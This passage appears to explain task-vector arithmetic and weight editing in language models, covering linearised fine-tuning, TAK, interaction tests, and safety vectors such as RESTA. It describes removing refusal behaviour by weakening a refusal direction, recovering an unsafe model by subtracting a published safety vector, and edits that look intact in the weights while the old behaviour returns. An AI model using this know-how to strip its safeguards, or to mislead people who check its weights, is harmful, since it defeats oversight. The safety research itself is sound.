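If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, the second and third rows would match. Adding ordinary vectors works much less well in the linearised model, so the non-linear part of the response must contribute. But subtracting a vector lowers accuracy on its task more in the linearised model. The linearised model also keeps a larger share of its single-task accuracy when vectors are added, because the tasks interfere less. Fine-tuning the linearised model directly keeps most of this advantage and recovers most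 of the lost single-task accuracy.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also measured interference by counting how many predictions on each task changed when they added the other task's vector. For ordinary CLIP, few predictions changed close to the pretrained weights, but many did when both coefficients exceeded 1.

Pretraining seems to be essential. Small CLIP networks fine-tuned from random weights reached 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but only 5.5% after the vectors were added, which is about chance. This fits the high barriers between image classifiers that share only their initial weights.

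Linearised fine-tuning takes more computation in training and in use, by a factor that doesn't grow with the model's size. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (Phan, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses it to reduce interference when tasks arrive one after another.

### Protecting other tasks without their data

Linearisation reduces interference but doesn't remove it. A further step is to penalise each new vector for changing the outputs on other tasks, which normally requires those tasks' data. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, avoid this with a method called TAK. In a linearised model, the average squared change that τ₂ causes in the outputs on task 1 is

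α₂² τ₂ᵀG₁τ₂

where G₁ is the Gauss–Newton matrix for task 1. Whoever holds the data for task 1 can compute G₁ once and share it instead of the data. Like *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, TAK approximates this matrix with two small ones per layer. It then combines the matrices for all other tasks into one pair per layer, so the cost of training doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

With the small CLIP model, adding eight TAK vectors gave an accuracy of 86.0%, compared with 78.8% for linearised fine-tuning without the penalty and 90.9% for eight separate models. Another method, which uses the other tasks' data, reached 85.6%. When Porrello and colleagues subtracted TAK vectors, target accuracy fell to 3.4%, while ImageNet accuracy dropped by only 0.9 points. TAK also made the choice of α less critical. With α = 1, TAK vectors gave 85.8%, while ordinary vectors gave only 32.0%, compared with 73.5%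 at their best α.

The advantage was smaller on six language tasks, where TAK reached 78.7% with T5-base, compared with 81.3% for the method with access to data. The penalty is only approximate in ordinary, non-linear models. When Porrello and colleagues fine-tuned only CLIP's attention layers in this way, accuracy was 83.1% at the best α and 60.3% at α = 1, so α still needed tuning.

TAK also requires developers to know which tasks to protect before they train a new vector. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) avoids linearisation by changing only weights that have little effect on the outputs across tasks. It reached 79.7% with the small CLIP model.

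### Testing whether two effects add up

Suppose vector 1 raises the score on task 1 by 10 points and lowers the score on task 2 by 3, while vector 2 raises task 2 by 10 and lowers task 1 by 3. If the vectors were perfectly disentangled, each would affect only its own task, and using both would raise each score by 10 points. If they interfere but their effects add up, each score rises by 10 − 3 = 7 points. If the measured gain is 2 points, the missing 5 were lost to an interaction between the vectors.

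In general, the interaction on one task is

I = s₁₂ − s₁ − s₂ + s₀

where s₀ is the original model's score, s₁ and s₂ are the scores with one vector each, and s₁₂ is the score with both. If task 1 starts at 50%, the scores are 50, 60, 47 and 52, and I = 52 − 60 − 47 + 50 = −5. To second order, I equals τ₁ᵀHτ₂. Each vector's own curvature is already part of its measured effect, so two effects can add up even if neither grows in proportion to α. Halving both vectors should shrink the interaction to a quarter, or −1.25 points, which provides a second check.

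I combines four scores, each with sampling noise. If each model answers a separate set of 500 questions and scores near 50%, the standard error of I is 4.5 points, twice that of a single score, so an interaction of −5 could easily be chance.

Testing all four models on the same questions is much more precise. For each question, score every model 1 or 0 and compute

d = c₁₂ − c₁ − c₂ + c₀

The average of d is the interaction, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. If d is −1 on 45 of the 500 questions, +1 on 20 and 0 on the rest, the average is still −5 points, but the standard error is now 1.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This standard error reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Testing whether the interaction is typical of the two tasks requires training new pairs of vectors with different random seeds.

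Two vectors can also appear to interact because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If each vector raises accuracy on a task from 88% to 98%, adding both can't raise it to 108%. Repeating the test with the logits of the correct answers shows whether the interaction is also present in the model's outputs or only in the accuracy.

### What a weight edit can do that an activation shift can't

Developers can also steer a model by changing its internal signals, or activations, while it runs. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare the two approaches. Consider a block that turns its input h into hidden features m and outputs Wm. To first order, a weight edit changes the output by

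(ΔW)m + WΔm

Shifting h can imitate the second term, because both change the features. It generally can't imitate the first term, which changes how the block uses its features, but a shift applied after the block can.

Even then, the two methods differ because a typical block in a language model adds its result to its input, giving x + wF(x). A weight edit can change w without affecting x, while a shift applied after the block acts only on the sum.

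Suppose w = 1 and F is a ReLU unit. Inputs of 2 and −2 then give outputs of 4 and −2. Setting w to zero halves the first output and leaves the second unchanged. A linear shift can't do this because it multiplies both outputs by the same factor. But it can double both, which no choice of w can do, because the ReLU contributes nothing when the input is −2.

In practice, the difference may be small. Adila and colleagues trained shifts applied after each block. These came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters. Training the shifts and weight edits together beat training either alone by up to 3.8%.

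Changing the weights can exactly reproduce some shifts in a network's signal. For example, replacing each matrix W that writes to the signal with W − ddᵀW removes the part of the signal that lies along a unit direction d. Changing these matrices can't reproduce the effect of adding the same vector for every input, because that vector doesn't depend on what the matrices are multiplied by.

### Old behaviour can return while the edit stays

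Later training may undo an edit built into the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues tested this on five language models with 3 to 14 billion weights in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026). One edit weakened the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, and another strengthened a direction for short answers. They then trained all the weights further, either by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning with a reward model. The table gives averages over the five models.

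| Measurement | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (%) | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

On average, supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect, although only about 0.1% of its examples were refusals. Reinforcement learning removed 2%. The two used different data, so the comparison doesn't show that one method preserves edits better.

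Glass and colleagues measured how much of the edit had disappeared from the weights with the recovery ratio

ρ = (‖dᵀW_later‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

The first measure is 0 if the weights along the edited direction are as weak as they were just after the edit, and 1 if they have regained their original strength. Its mean over all 20 runs was 0.004, and even for the refusal edit after supervised fine-tuning it was only 0.010. By a second measure, which compares the whole update with the edit, training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run.

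This can happen in the two-weight network. Starting from (1, 1), an edit that cuts a to 0.5 halves the output. If later training raises b to 2, the product is 1 again, although a is still 0.5. Someone who checked only a would find the edit intact and wrongly conclude that it still works.

Finding an edit in the weights is therefore poor evidence that the model still behaves as intended. Glass and colleagues think the models learned to refuse through other mechanisms, but they didn't identify these mechanisms or test whether applying the same edit again would work. The edit still had some effect. After the same supervised fine-tuning, edited models refused 61% of harmful requests, compared with 94% for unedited models.

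### Adding back lost refusals

Fine-tuning an aligned model on ordinary data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) repaired this with a method called RESTA. They fine-tuned a copy of the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the copy's weights from the aligned model's. They added the resulting safety vector v to fine-tuned models, scaled by α = 0.5.

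They used this indirect route because alignment training usually teaches helpfulness and safety together, so the difference between a model before and after alignment contains both. Publishing the vector also lets anyone with the aligned model recover the unsafe copy by subtracting the vector.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on Chinese, Hindi, English, code and mathematics. On three existing sets of harmful questions, the models trained with LoRA gave harmful answers 18.6% of the time on average. Applying RESTA and randomly deleting some of the fine-tuning changes reduced this to 5.1%. For full fine-tuning, the rate fell from 9.2% to 1.5%, the same as the original model's rate. Task performance fell by an average of 2.41% with LoRA and 0.47% with full fine-tuning.

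The reasoning behind RESTA also explains how it can go too far. Suppose that fine-tuning taught the new task but also moved the model by −λv. After the repair, the error that remains is

−(λ − α)v

With α = 0.5, a model that lost λ = 0.7 is still 0.2 short, while one that lost λ = 0.2 overshoots by 0.3. Overshooting can make a model refuse harmless requests. In practice λ is unknown, and the results of Glass and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can also change refusals through other directions. Adding v may still help then, but it wouldn't return the model to its earlier weights.

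The loss in task performance can be much larger. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), which proposes a competing method, found that RESTA reduced harmful answers well but badly damaged performance on three fine-tuning tasks. It attributes this damage to RESTA changing all the weights. Studies also use different vectors. Because the original harmful data wasn't available, *SafeMERGE* (2025) built its own version of RESTA from other questions and tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5.

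Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, also measured over-refusal. They compared eight public models from the Llama-3.2-1B family with the family's aligned model, with higher scores being better. On average, the eight scored 4.9 points lower on safety and 9.5 points lower on general ability, but 2.6 points higher on accepting harmless requests.

The eight models vary widely around these averages, so a single α is unlikely to suit all of them. Two of the models account for about four fifths of the total loss in safety, and one was 6.2 points safer than the aligned model before any repair.

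Han and Takahashi's method makes a much smaller edit, based on a safety direction in the aligned model's activations. It raised safety by about 8.5 points on the same eight models, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. On models from the Qwen3-1.7B family, both of those measures worsened more as safety improved. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) similarly writes the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights.

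Anyone repairing a model this way should test several values of α on that model, measuring how often it refuses harmful requests, how often it accepts harmless ones, and how well it performs its tasks. Some of the harmless requests should sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, because over-refusal often appears first on requests like these. Further fine-tuning can undo the repair even when it leaves the added vector almost intact, so the tests should be repeated after every later round of training.
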